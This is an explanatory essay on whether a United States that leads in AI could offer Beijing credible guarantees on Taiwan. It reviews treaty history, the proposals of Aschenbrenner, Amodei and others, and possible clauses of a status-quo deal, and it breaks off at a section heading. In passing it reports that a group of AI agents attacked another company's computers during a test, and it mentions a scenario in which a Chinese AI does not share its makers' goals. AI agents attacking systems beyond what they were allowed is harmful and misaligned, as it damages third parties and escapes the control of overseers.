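# What a dominant United States could offer Beijing on Taiwan, and whether Beijing could believe it

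## What is the dispute over Taiwan, and what has Washington already promised?

Taiwan is an island democracy off the coast of mainland China. The People's Republic of China (PRC) has never governed Taiwan but claims it as Chinese territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and declines to say whether it would fight to defend it. Some people who want the United States to win the race to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have at least a rough plan for the dispute, which is to win first and then offer Beijing terms from a position so strong that Beijing has good reason to accept. The terms might include a guarantee that Taiwan's present position will not change, limits on American arms sales, and a share of the benefits of AI. Whether Beijing would accept depends on what it wants and whether it could believe Washington's promises, and both questions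 are much older than AI.

### How Taiwan came to govern itself

The Qing Empire took control of Taiwan in 1683 and gave it up to Japan in 1895, after losing a war. Japan held the island as a colony until 1945, when it lost the Second World War and the Republic of China (ROC) took control. Chinese revolutionaries had founded the ROC on the mainland in 1912. In 1949 the Communist Party defeated the ROC government in a civil war on the mainland and founded the PRC. The ROC government retreated to Taiwan, where it still uses the name Republic of China.

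For decades that government was a dictatorship. Its ruling party, the Kuomintang (KMT), imposed martial law and favoured families who had arrived from the mainland over the much larger local population. Martial law ended in 1987. Taiwan's voters first elected their whole legislature directly in 1992 and their president in 1996, and since 2000 the presidency has passed peacefully between the two main parties three times, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Taiwan* (2026). The island now has 23.2 million people and makes a great many of the world's semiconductors, and in 2025 it was one of the five largest trading partners of the United States in goods.

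Taiwan's parties disagree about the mainland. President Lai Ching-te, of the Democratic Progressive Party, asserts that Taiwan is a sovereign country and warns of annexation. The KMT wants lower tensions and is open to eventual unification if the mainland becomes democratic. The KMT and a smaller ally control the legislature, and the next presidential election is in January 2028. Any settlement between Washington and Beijing would therefore also have to be acceptable to Taiwan's voters.

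The arrangement that all sides call the *status quo* grew out of this. Taiwan governs itself without formal independence, and neither side of the strait changes that by force or declaration.

### What Beijing claims

Under its "one-China principle", Beijing claims that there is one China, that Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and that the PRC's government is the only legal government of the whole. It regards the dispute as left over from the Chinese civil war and says foreign states have no right to interfere.

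China's legislature put much of this into a statute, the National People’s Congress' *Anti-Secession Law* (2005), at a time when Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, was speaking of one country on each side of the strait. Article 8 of the law sets three conditions for what it terms "non-peaceful means":

- "Taiwan independence" forces bring about the island's secession in fact, under any name or by any means.
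- Major incidents occur that would entail its secession.
- The possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted".

Everyone could see a declaration of independence, but whether the possibilities for peaceful unification have been exhausted is a matter of judgment, and the law sets no deadline or test for it. China's cabinet and its Central Military Commission decide on the use of force and then report to the legislature's standing committee. In the English text, the state "shall employ" non-peaceful means, but the Chinese text uses 得, which ordinarily means "may" in legal drafting, so Article 8 reads more like a permission than a duty.

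Under the same law, Beijing offers to negotiate with Taiwan on an equal footing, in stages if necessary, and to let the island keep a different system and "a high degree of autonomy" after a peaceful unification. China's leader, Xi Jinping, still promises to strive for peaceful reunification, but he also says he "will never promise to renounce the use of force", according to the Congressional Research Service.

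Beijing has also found uses for the law short of war. In June 2024, as CSIS's *Employing “Non-Peaceful” Means Against Taiwan* describes, the Chinese government cited it when announcing 22 articles on the criminal punishment of independence leaders and advocates. (CSIS is a think tank in Washington.)

### What Washington has promised

In January 1950 President Truman indicated that he would not intervene if the PRC tried to take Taiwan. He reversed course in June, after war broke out in Korea, and sent the Seventh Fleet to prevent an invasion. The United States signed a defence treaty with the ROC in 1954 and continued to recognise it as the government of all China until the end of 1978. When President Carter switched recognition to Beijing, he also ended the treaty, effective January 1, 1980. No American commitment since then has included a promise to fight for Taiwan.

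Three joint statements with Beijing, the communiqués, took the treaty's place at the centre of policy. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. “One-China” Policy and Taiwan* (2025) gives their main terms:

- **1972:** Washington acknowledges that Chinese on both sides of the strait hold that there is one China and that Taiwan belongs to it, and reaffirms its interest in a peaceful settlement.
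- **1979** (issued in December 1978): Washington recognises the PRC as the sole legal government of China and keeps only unofficial ties with Taiwan.
- **1982:** Washington states that it intends to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually, a statement that President Reagan hedged in the same year with six private assurances to Taipei.

Washington "acknowledges" Beijing's claim to Taiwan without agreeing with it. Under its "one-China *policy*", the United States accepts the part of Beijing's "one-China *principle*" that says the PRC is China's only legal government, but not the part that says Taiwan belongs to the PRC. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the United States takes no side on Taiwan's sovereignty and regards its final status as undetermined.

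Beijing maintains that every country with which it has diplomatic relations has accepted its one-China principle. Congress has disputed this in legislation, and a resolution before the current Congress would urge the President to drop the US one-China policy and treat Taiwan as an independent country. The resolution is only a proposal, but a president who wanted to give Beijing more than the present formula would be dealing with this Congress.

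The communiqués are commitments of the executive branch. The strongest legal commitment is to Taiwan, and it is a statute, the U.S. Congress' *Taiwan Relations Act* (1979). Legislators who worried about the island after the end of the treaty added security provisions to Carter's bill. Under the act the United States "will make available" the arms that Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability". The President and Congress decide which arms those are, based solely on their judgment of Taiwan's needs. The act also makes it American policy to keep the capacity to resist force or coercion against the island, and to regard any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, as a threat to peace and "of grave concern".

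Maintaining the capacity to resist does not commit the United States to using it. If a threat to Taiwan arises, the act requires the President to inform Congress promptly, and the President and Congress then determine "appropriate action" by constitutional processes. Fighting, imposing sanctions, or doing very little would all comply with the act.

The United States does not say whether it would fight for Taiwan, a practice officials and scholars call *strategic ambiguity*. The usual argument for it is that doubt restrains both Beijing and Taipei. Beijing has to plan for American intervention, and Taipei cannot count on American help if it declares independence. The drawback is that either government may misjudge what the United States would do.

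Later Congresses have reaffirmed the act many times without adding a promise to defend Taiwan. A 2021 provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* makes it policy to maintain the capacity to resist a "fait accompli", meaning a Chinese invasion that seizes the island before American forces can respond effectively. Like the act, it does not commit the United States to use that capacity. A 2018 statute commits the United States to counter efforts to change the status quo, but a companion clause bars reading it as an authorisation of military force.

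Under this ambiguous policy, presidents can make the United States sound more or less willing to defend Taiwan. During a summit in Beijing in May 2026, President Trump told Fox News that he did not want Taiwan to "go independent" and then have Americans "travel 9,500 miles to fight a war". Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress the next month that policy on Taiwan had not changed. Both men may have been right, since the policy leaves open whether the United States would fight for Taiwan.

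Washington has long said that it "does not support" independence for Taiwan. Beijing wants it to say that it "opposes" independence, which would put the United States on record against one outcome. According to China's account of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, he urged the Americans to adopt the stronger word. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, hours after Taiwan's government had said that the island was not the focus of the talks (Outlook India, *Trump Xi Taiwan*, 2026). Trump used the old wording there, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Xinhua had every reason to print "opposes" if Trump had said it, so the weaker wording is fairly good evidence that he did not.

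### Assurances and the commitment problem

When Washington tells Beijing that it does not support independence for Taiwan, it is reassuring Beijing as well as describing a policy. A settlement after an AI race would need much more reassurance, and three terms from the study of bargaining help in judging it.

An *assurance* is a promise not to harm or exploit the other side if it complies. An assurance is *credible* when the other side believes that whoever made it will want to keep it when the time comes, or will have no choice. A *commitment problem* exists when a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it.

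Suppose a tenant has complained to the city about a broken boiler, and the landlord gives an assurance that the rent won't go up if the tenant withdraws the complaint. Both prefer this deal to a hearing, which would cost them more. But once the complaint is withdrawn, the landlord has no reason to hold the rent down. The tenant expects this and goes to the hearing, even if the landlord made the offer sincerely. A signed lease that fixed the rent would make the promise credible, because a court would enforce it.

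In the plan to win the AI race and then bargain, Beijing is the tenant, and no court stands above the two governments.

### How large the American lead in AI is

The plan also needs the United States to be far ahead. It is ahead, by most measures, and the distance comes to months.

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index of what AI models can do. Every leading model on that index since 2023 has come from the United States. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been about four months behind the best closed models since January. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so this gap is a rough guide to China's position.

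Figures from the autumn of 2026 differ on how far American AI models lead Chinese ones. On October 5 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). He compared scores on one benchmark, LiveBench, where the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached 81.1 against 83.4 for the best American model. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, on which the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, a gap of 28 per cent.

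New releases explain some of the difference, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that set Chinese models back slightly. The choice of test probably explains more. A benchmark on which the leading models all score above 80 can show only small gaps between them. Lags in months are easier to compare but also need care. Tom's Hardware suggested that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months, because Washington had tightened the rules on renting out advanced chips in Asia and American companies had made it harder to train rival models on their models' outputs. It supported this with an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months that appears to concern cyber skills alone. The source of that estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed the strongest open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best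 closed models.

A lag of four to nine months is a reasonable summary, though whether it is growing or shrinking is disputed. Even a precise number would leave out much of what matters for Taiwan, because benchmarks cover only models that outsiders can test. They do not measure how many chips a country can use (where China is much further behind), what companies have not released, or how well an army or an industry uses the models it has.

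Above all, they don't show how much a lead of several months is worth in a confrontation. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be to feel able to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that nobody had a clear answer and that the policies she looked at implied only that a larger lead was better.

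Bargaining from dominance would require something much greater, a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough for a state to impose its preferred outcomes and keep the ability to do so. No state has such an advantage in AI, and nobody knows how many months of lead would produce one, or whether any number would. The proposals for a settlement with Beijing assume that the United States will gain this advantage.

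## Who proposes bargaining with Beijing from an AI lead, and what would they offer?

The best-known plan to win first and bargain afterwards takes up three sentences of *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might arrive within the decade, and that the United States had to build it before China did. Once it is clear that the United States "will decisively win", he wrote, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. Washington would guarantee "noninterference in their affairs" and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety norms and a nonproliferation regime, which presumably means giving up any superintelligence of their own.

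### Why Aschenbrenner would wait

Aschenbrenner's model of a decisive win is the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition had technology perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great a military advantage, and could even let the leader find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons. If AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, a lead of months might be enough. He would like a lead of about two years, but the present one is four to nine months.

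He gives two reasons for holding the offer back until then. One is that a treaty made during a close race would not last. Governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could leave them behind for good. Each would be tempted to start a secret crash programme and would know that the other was too. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have escaped retaliation by cheating and building more. He thinks limits on AI would be more like an agreement to hold no warheads, under which the first country to rebuild a few would have dominated the other. This is the strongest part of his case because Washington would face the same temptation, so the argument does not depend on Beijing being unusually dishonest.

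Aschenbrenner's other reason is that the Chinese will know they cannot win, so "their only option is to come to the table". But in the same sentence he says the offer would also help to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the Western effort. If China can still attempt sabotage, it has another option, and part of what Washington offers is in exchange for not using it. How much Washington must offer for that depends on how much damage China could still do, which Aschenbrenner does not estimate.

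Aschenbrenner also cites a precedent. The United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology, they agreed not to build weapons, and American military power backed the arrangement. He calls this the only path that has been shown to work. But it did not work on America's main rivals. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and China in 1964, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 accepted both as nuclear powers. In the AI version, the United States would ask China to accept the position that the treaty gave to countries without the bomb.

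Aschenbrenner's offer doesn't mention Taiwan, although he had clearly thought about it. Elsewhere in the essay he writes that the Communist Party regards taking Taiwan as its destiny, and he notes that some observers expected China to be ready to invade by about 2027, roughly when he expected AI to match humans. He also compares the concentration of chipmaking on the island to having most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960. So he expected the two crises to arrive together, but he proposed no guarantee for the island, no limit on arms sales and no procedure for settling its future. The passage is short, and he may not have worked out the details, but Beijing would ask about Taiwan early.

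### Amodei's coalition

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed a related strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted an "entente" of democracies to gain a clear advantage in AI by controlling the supply chain, building quickly and keeping advanced chips from authoritarian states. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary in the Journal of Political Risk, identified one element as new, the use of AI's benefits as a "sweetener" for autocracies that stop competing. Aschenbrenner's offer combines such benefits with noninterference, which Amodei's strategy does not include. Amodei's writing in 2026 suggests that he would not want to include it.

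In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* called for democracies to use AI to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He wrote that a coalition with a large enough lead could contain autocracies and limit their use of AI for repression. He also raised a stronger position that someone might take, that people cannot accept autocracy at all once AI is powerful. An official in Beijing who read this would not expect to be left alone after losing. Amodei was more specific about Taiwan than Aschenbrenner, but his specifics concerned its defense. He listed helping Taiwan against cyberattacks as a high priority and thought autonomous drones would probably be key to defending the island.

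Anthropic's own paper, *2028* (2026), followed in May. It describes a lead as a "fundamental prerequisite" for democracies to get "favorable terms with authoritarian states". Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it says would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. The paper does not specify the terms, and it mentions Taiwan only in a list of democracies whose companies make the most advanced chips. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, after which one side has won for good. That makes the paper hard to combine with Aschenbrenner's plan, in which Washington makes its offer when victory becomes certain. If the contest continues indefinitely, Washington can always find a reason to wait for a larger lead.

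In June Amodei came closer to stating terms. Under the plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, members of a coalition would share chips and the economic benefits of AI, help defend one another, and deny chips to adversaries outside the coalition. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs" but would have to reject AI-powered repression. Ideally the whole world would join. China could therefore have the benefits only if the Communist Party gave up methods of control it already uses, which is a kind of interference even as a condition of entry.

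Amodei's June essay does not mention Taiwan, but the coalition he proposes could hardly control the supply of advanced chips without it. If Taiwan joined on the same terms as other members, the promise of mutual defence would cover it, and the United States would have replaced strategic ambiguity with something like the treaty it ended in 1980. Beijing would see that as a major setback.

By September he no longer wanted to leave all the negotiating until later. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) had attacked another company's computers during a test. In response, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in three steps. In the last step, democracies would seek coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". But The Indian Express' *Anthropic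 co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he insisted a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he still backed restrictions on chips.

Chinese state media criticized the essay. The Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. China Daily objected that a global safety framework without China was "not quite global", but welcomed the planned talks between the two governments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Editorials are a poor guide to what Beijing would accept in private, but these suggest that many Chinese readers will see an offer that comes with chip controls as containment.

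### Two other versions of the deal

In *Chips for Peace*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024), a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, proposes a group of states that would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and together keep dangerous systems from spreading to states outside the group. The title echoes President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from the chips and data centres that advanced AI needs.

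O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join, but notes that the plan would be much weaker without China if China managed to build its own chip industry. That would give him a reason to admit China when the West's leverage was failing, whereas Aschenbrenner would make his offer when that leverage was at its height.

O'Keefe's article mentions Taiwan as the home of TSMC, which made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips when he wrote, but doesn't discuss the dispute over the island. His means of enforcement still depends on who controls Taiwan, because the threat to cut off chips to a party that cheats works only while the main factory is under friendly control. Any concession that brought Taiwan closer to Beijing's control would weaken the agreement it was meant to secure, at least until other places could make the same chips.

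The remaining version comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario with two endings that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the slower ending, an American company pauses to make its AI safe and ends up with a superintelligence that does what its overseers want. China's AI is weaker and does not share its makers' goals, and the United States negotiates a deal (TBPN Digest, *AI 2027 scenario*, 2025). The deal is mainly with the Chinese AI itself, which gets resources in distant space in return for its cooperation. This does not help a negotiator with Taiwan, because the Chinese government is hardly a party to the bargain and space is not what it wants from Washington, though the scenario may be a fair guess about a world with two superintelligences.

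### Does "noninterference in their affairs" cover Taiwan?

Aschenbrenner's offer of noninterference is the closest of these terms to a promise about Taiwan. Whether it covers the island depends on who is reading, because Beijing calls Taiwan an internal affair and Washington does not.

The United States has used these words before. In the 1982 communiqué, it stated that it had no intention of "interfering in China's internal affairs". The communiqué mainly concerned American arms sales to Taiwan, which continued. Beijing concluded that Washington had broken its word, which Washington denied. Beijing would read a new guarantee in the same words with that history in mind.

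Aschenbrenner probably meant only mainland affairs, since he refers to Taiwan, though not by name, as "a free neighboring nation". On this reading, the United States would promise not to use its advantage to weaken or remove the Communist Party. That would be a serious concession from a state with the powers he imagines, and Amodei's proposal to degrade autocracies from within would break that promise. But the Taiwan Relations Act would stand, arms sales would continue, and Beijing would gain nothing on Taiwan.

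Washington would be committing to far more under Beijing's own reading. If Taiwan is an internal affair, selling it weapons and preparing to fight for it are both interference. The United States would have to stop both, and Congress would have to change the Taiwan Relations Act. China could then blockade or invade Taiwan without breaking the agreement. Nothing in Aschenbrenner's essay suggests that he would accept this.

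Diplomats might prefer to leave the phrase vague, as they did with "acknowledges" in 1972. The United States would then keep selling arms, Beijing would protest each sale as a breach, and Washington would be committed to almost nothing beyond present policy. That policy has kept the peace so far, but both sides have tolerated a vague formula partly because each kept the means to respond if the other stretched it. Under Aschenbrenner's deal, China would have given up the most powerful of those means. A dispute over one arms sale could also threaten the rest of the agreement, because Beijing might argue that it was no longer bound by the limits on its AI.

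A workable offer would therefore have to name Taiwan and say what each side may do there.

### The case for negotiating before anyone wins

Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, replied to Aschenbrenner in September 2024 with *Panda vs. Eagle*. Brakel (2024) doubts that anyone can win such a race, because Aschenbrenner himself concedes that nobody knows how to control systems much smarter than humans. He also thinks that China and Russia would probably attack first if they saw the United States nearing a decisive advantage. If he is right, an offer made only once their defeat is certain may come too late.

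Brakel thought Beijing might be willing to talk. He pointed to Chinese scientists who had warned about the dangers of AI, and to a meeting of the party's Central Committee in July 2024 at which Xi gave AI risk a prominent place. He mentioned Taiwan once, as one of several disputes that should not stop the two governments from cooperating on AI safety. In effect, he would leave the island out of the bargain, which makes an early agreement easier to reach but leaves the most likely cause of a war between the two countries unresolved.

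Max Tegmark, the institute's president, criticized the coalition strategy more broadly in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling it "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests.

The *AI 2027* team now recommends an early deal as well. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, depicts the United States and China agreeing to a verified ban on runaway AI self-improvement, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of careful work. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (July 2026) previewed a report along these lines, which calls for a deal among all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the two leaders.

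Verification is meant to answer Aschenbrenner's main objection. He expects early treaties to fail because a country could cheat and race ahead in secret. Inspectors, or monitoring devices built into the chips, are meant to catch the cheating in time. In January 2026 Amodei was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons, and in September he still stressed how hard it would be to verify compliance. O'Keefe is more hopeful, but grants that nobody knows how well monitoring built into chips would hold up against a determined and well-funded state.

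Most of the disagreement depends on whether each side could detect a secret programme within weeks. If they could, the case for waiting until victory would be much weaker. If neither could, Aschenbrenner's own regime would also have trouble catching cheats, though a cheat who started years behind would be less dangerous than one who started level. Neither camp can yet show whether such detection is possible.

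### What the two governments have actually agreed

While the advocates argued about order and terms, Washington and Beijing began to talk. An earlier attempt came in November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open a channel on AI. In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, the two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The dialogue covers risks and benefits, and Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that the two sides would also set up a channel for AI incidents.

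Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on November 10, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two governments to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them, and to use the new channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen later that month would advance the dialogue, and warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

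This is very different from the deal Aschenbrenner imagined. On Bessent's account, China gives up no capability and the United States guarantees nothing about China's affairs. Both accept the same modest duties, and either can withdraw without losing much. Taiwan is not among the topics he listed, although Xi raised it with Trump at the same September summit. The two governments have so far kept AI and Taiwan separate, as Brakel would like. A settlement negotiated from strength would have to combine them.

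The talks show that the two governments can discuss AI while competing over it. Some advocates of winning first had doubted that such talks would achieve much. The talks have produced no limits, so they don't test Aschenbrenner's claim that limits agreed in a close race would collapse. In September Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and later that month he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

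## Would a guarantee of the status quo give Beijing what it wants?

The simplest promise about Taiwan that Washington could add to such an offer is that the island's present position will not change. Nobody could sign it in that form, because the two sides of the strait disagree about who is changing what. In May 2026 President Lai wrote that Taiwan maintains the status quo and that China is the real source of changes to it, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan Fared during the 2026 Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). Days later, as Hernandez (2026) reported, a spokesperson for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office called Lai "the biggest source of instability". A negotiator would have to replace the phrase with a list of things the United States will and will not do. Four clauses would cover most of it:

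1. The United States will not recognise Taiwan as a state.
2. The United States opposes Taiwan's independence.
3. The United States will keep no bases or troops on Taiwan.
4. The United States will not obstruct a settlement that both sides of the strait accept.

### What each clause would change

Washington has not recognised a government in Taipei since it switched recognition to Beijing in 1979, so the first clause would change nothing immediately. Its value to Beijing lies in ruling out future recognition, which a dominant United States could grant without much fear of the response. A breach would be obvious, because recognition is a public act, but a president could move a long way towards recognition without breaching the clause. In May Trump said twice that he would speak to Lai, which no sitting American president has done with a Taiwanese president since 1979. Beijing would want the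 clause to cover calls, visits and titles, while Washington would want to keep it narrow.

The second clause would replace the present wording, "does not support", with "opposes", which suggests that the United States will act rather than only withhold support. Jennifer Welch, who handled China and Taiwan at the National Security Council under Biden and Trump, told Bloomberg that opposing independence implies an active effort to contain what Beijing sees as pro-independence forces (Business Standard, *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call*). Beijing counts Taiwan's elected president among those forces. The KMT's chair, Cheng Li-wun, said before the May summit that public American opposition to independence would "completely align" with her party's position. Washington would therefore be taking a side in Taiwan's elections as well as in the dispute.

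It would be hard to tell whether Washington was keeping this clause. Anyone can check whether officials say they "oppose" independence, but the two governments would probably never agree on how much Washington must do to oppose it. Officials can also drop a phrase as easily as they adopt it. In February 2025 the State Department deleted the sentence about not supporting independence from its fact sheet on Taiwan, and Beijing protested. By November 2026 Trump was using the sentence again. American officials have long had a halfway formula, that the United States opposes unilateral changes to the status quo by either side. Beijing wants more than that, because under that formula Chinese coercion and a Taiwanese declaration of independence count as the same kind of offence.

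The third clause would restore what Beijing won in 1979, when the last American forces left Taiwan. Beijing had made their withdrawal a condition of normal relations. A small number later returned as trainers, as Taiwan's then president, Tsai Ing-wen, confirmed in 2021. A ban on bases would not require Washington to give up anything it now has, while a ban on all troops would end the training or move it elsewhere. Satellites would reveal a base but not a few dozen instructors. A clause about troops would also not cover the autonomous drones that Amodei has in mind for the island's defence.

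The fourth clause is close to what American officials already say. David Perdue, the ambassador to China, said in October 2025 that the administration had told Xi it wanted the dispute "resolved peacefully" and without coercion (Taipei Times, 2025). Before the May summit, Rubio said Washington did not want any "forced or compelled change", according to PBS's *The best case scenario for Taiwan from the Trump-Xi summit*. Neither statement rules out unification if Taiwan chooses it.

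Beijing would still have a reason to want the clause in writing. It suspects that Washington would keep Taiwan apart from China for strategic reasons, whatever the Taiwanese wanted, and some American officials have encouraged the suspicion. In 2021 Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that Taiwan sits at a "critical node" in the chain of islands off China's coast. Washington also has a motive to keep the two apart because America's AI companies depend on Taiwan's chip factories.

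A dispute over this clause would be about what "accept" means. If a Taiwanese government signed an agreement during a blockade, Beijing would call it a settlement, while Washington would call it a surrender. Washington would want a test of acceptance, such as a referendum free of military pressure. Beijing holds that Taiwan's future is for all Chinese people to decide, so it would object to a vote by Taiwan alone.

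### What Xi asked for in 2026, and what he got

Beijing has pressed hardest for the second clause. Xi told President Biden in November 2024 that the United States should "oppose" independence if it wanted peace, and in 2025 China privately asked the Trump administration to adopt the word, according to Business Standard.

In Beijing in May 2026, Xi warned Trump that mishandling Taiwan could bring "clashes and even conflicts" and restated his opposition to independence. "I heard him out," Trump told reporters on the flight home, according to the Associated Press. "I didn't make a comment." Trump also said that when Xi asked him whether he would defend the island, he declined to discuss it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) concluded that Beijing had obtained neither the new word nor a "grand bargain" trading American commitments to Taiwan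 for Chinese concessions on trade. But the two governments issued no joint statement, and Trump's remarks about Taiwan were inconsistent enough to worry people in Taipei.

In September Xi made the request publicly. According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), he hoped the United States would "adhere to the correct position of opposing 'Taiwan independence'". "Adhere" is a clever choice because it presents the new wording as Washington's existing position.

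Trump's answer on Taiwan is not public. ANI's *Xi Jinping urges US to oppose 'Taiwan Independence'* gives his reply from the same Chinese account, which covers trade, AI and the two men's friendship, but not Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reports that the American fact sheet on the visit did not mention Taiwan either. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that Perdue said the day after the talks that policy had not changed. Beijing's silence about Trump's answer suggests that he did not agree to the word "oppose".

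At his third meeting of the year with Xi, in Shenzhen in November, Trump repeated the old formula. In Xinhua's account, Xi said the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to the relationship. The account does not have him asking for "oppose" again. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) translated the line as "keep doing the right thing". If that is closer to the original, Beijing may have been content with some of what Washington was doing, perhaps its long delay of an arms package.

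The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a slogan that Chinese officials introduced in May. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, thought in September that Xi was trying to link that slogan to opposing independence. If he is right, Beijing may try to put into the plan the statement against independence that Trump would not make.

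### Why a frozen dispute may count as a loss

All four clauses concern things Beijing wants to prevent, and none brings Taiwan closer to Beijing's rule. The Chinese government's 2022 white paper, *The Taiwan Question and China's Reunification in the New Era*, describes unification as indispensable to "national rejuvenation", the goal by which the Communist Party asks to be judged. The paper calls peaceful unification the first choice and keeps force as a last resort. It also omits the promise in earlier white papers that Beijing would send no troops or administrators to the island after unification.

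Xi's recent statements are consistent with this. On November 12, 2026, a week before the Shenzhen meeting, he called reunification a historic mission that must be achieved. He said Beijing would pursue it peacefully under "one country, two systems", according to the Ukrainian site Obozrevatel's *Трамп зробив гучну заяву щодо Тайваню на перемовинах із Сі Цзіньпіном*. Beijing wants Washington to endorse that goal as well as oppose independence, according to Chatham House's *Trump’s approach to Taiwan could jeopardize its future* (2026).

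A government that promises unification can tolerate the status quo for a long time if it can describe it as a stage on the way, as Beijing has done since 1949. Beijing could no longer do that if it signed an agreement making the status quo permanent. Xi, who is expected to seek a fourth term in 2027, would be breaking his vow not to leave the issue to the next generation. A permanent guarantee of separation would also be good evidence that the third of the Anti-Secession Law's conditions for using force had been met.

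But Beijing has to compare the guarantee with what would happen without one, and an American advantage in AI would change the comparison. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing values unification at 10, permanent separation without formal independence at 3, and formal independence at 0. It thinks waiting gives it a 40 per cent chance of unification and a 60 per cent chance that things stay as they are. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3, or 5.8. A guarantee that froze the dispute for good would be worth 3, so Beijing should refuse it.

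Now suppose the United States becomes dominant. Beijing no longer sees any chance of unification, and sees a 50 per cent chance that Washington will one day back formal independence. No deal is then worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0, or 1.5, so the guarantee, worth 3, is now attractive. If the fourth clause preserved even a 10 per cent chance of peaceful unification, the guarantee would be worth 3.7.

The example assumes that Beijing believes the guarantee and that its only alternative is to wait, and both may be wrong. It also assumes that Beijing accepts how weak it has become. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes a spreading view in China that the country is rising and the United States is declining. A leader who holds that view will think the first calculation still applies, and will see little reason to give up his chance of unification for a guarantee.

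Formal independence would be worse for Beijing than a freeze. It would be a public and probably irreversible defeat, and the Anti-Secession Law would put heavy pressure on the government to fight a war it might lose. A freeze would leave Beijing's claim intact, and the party could tell the public that the Americans had finally come out against independence. So a guarantee has some value to Beijing, and more if it leaves open unification by consent than if it declares the matter closed.

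### Three proposals for a bargain or a balance

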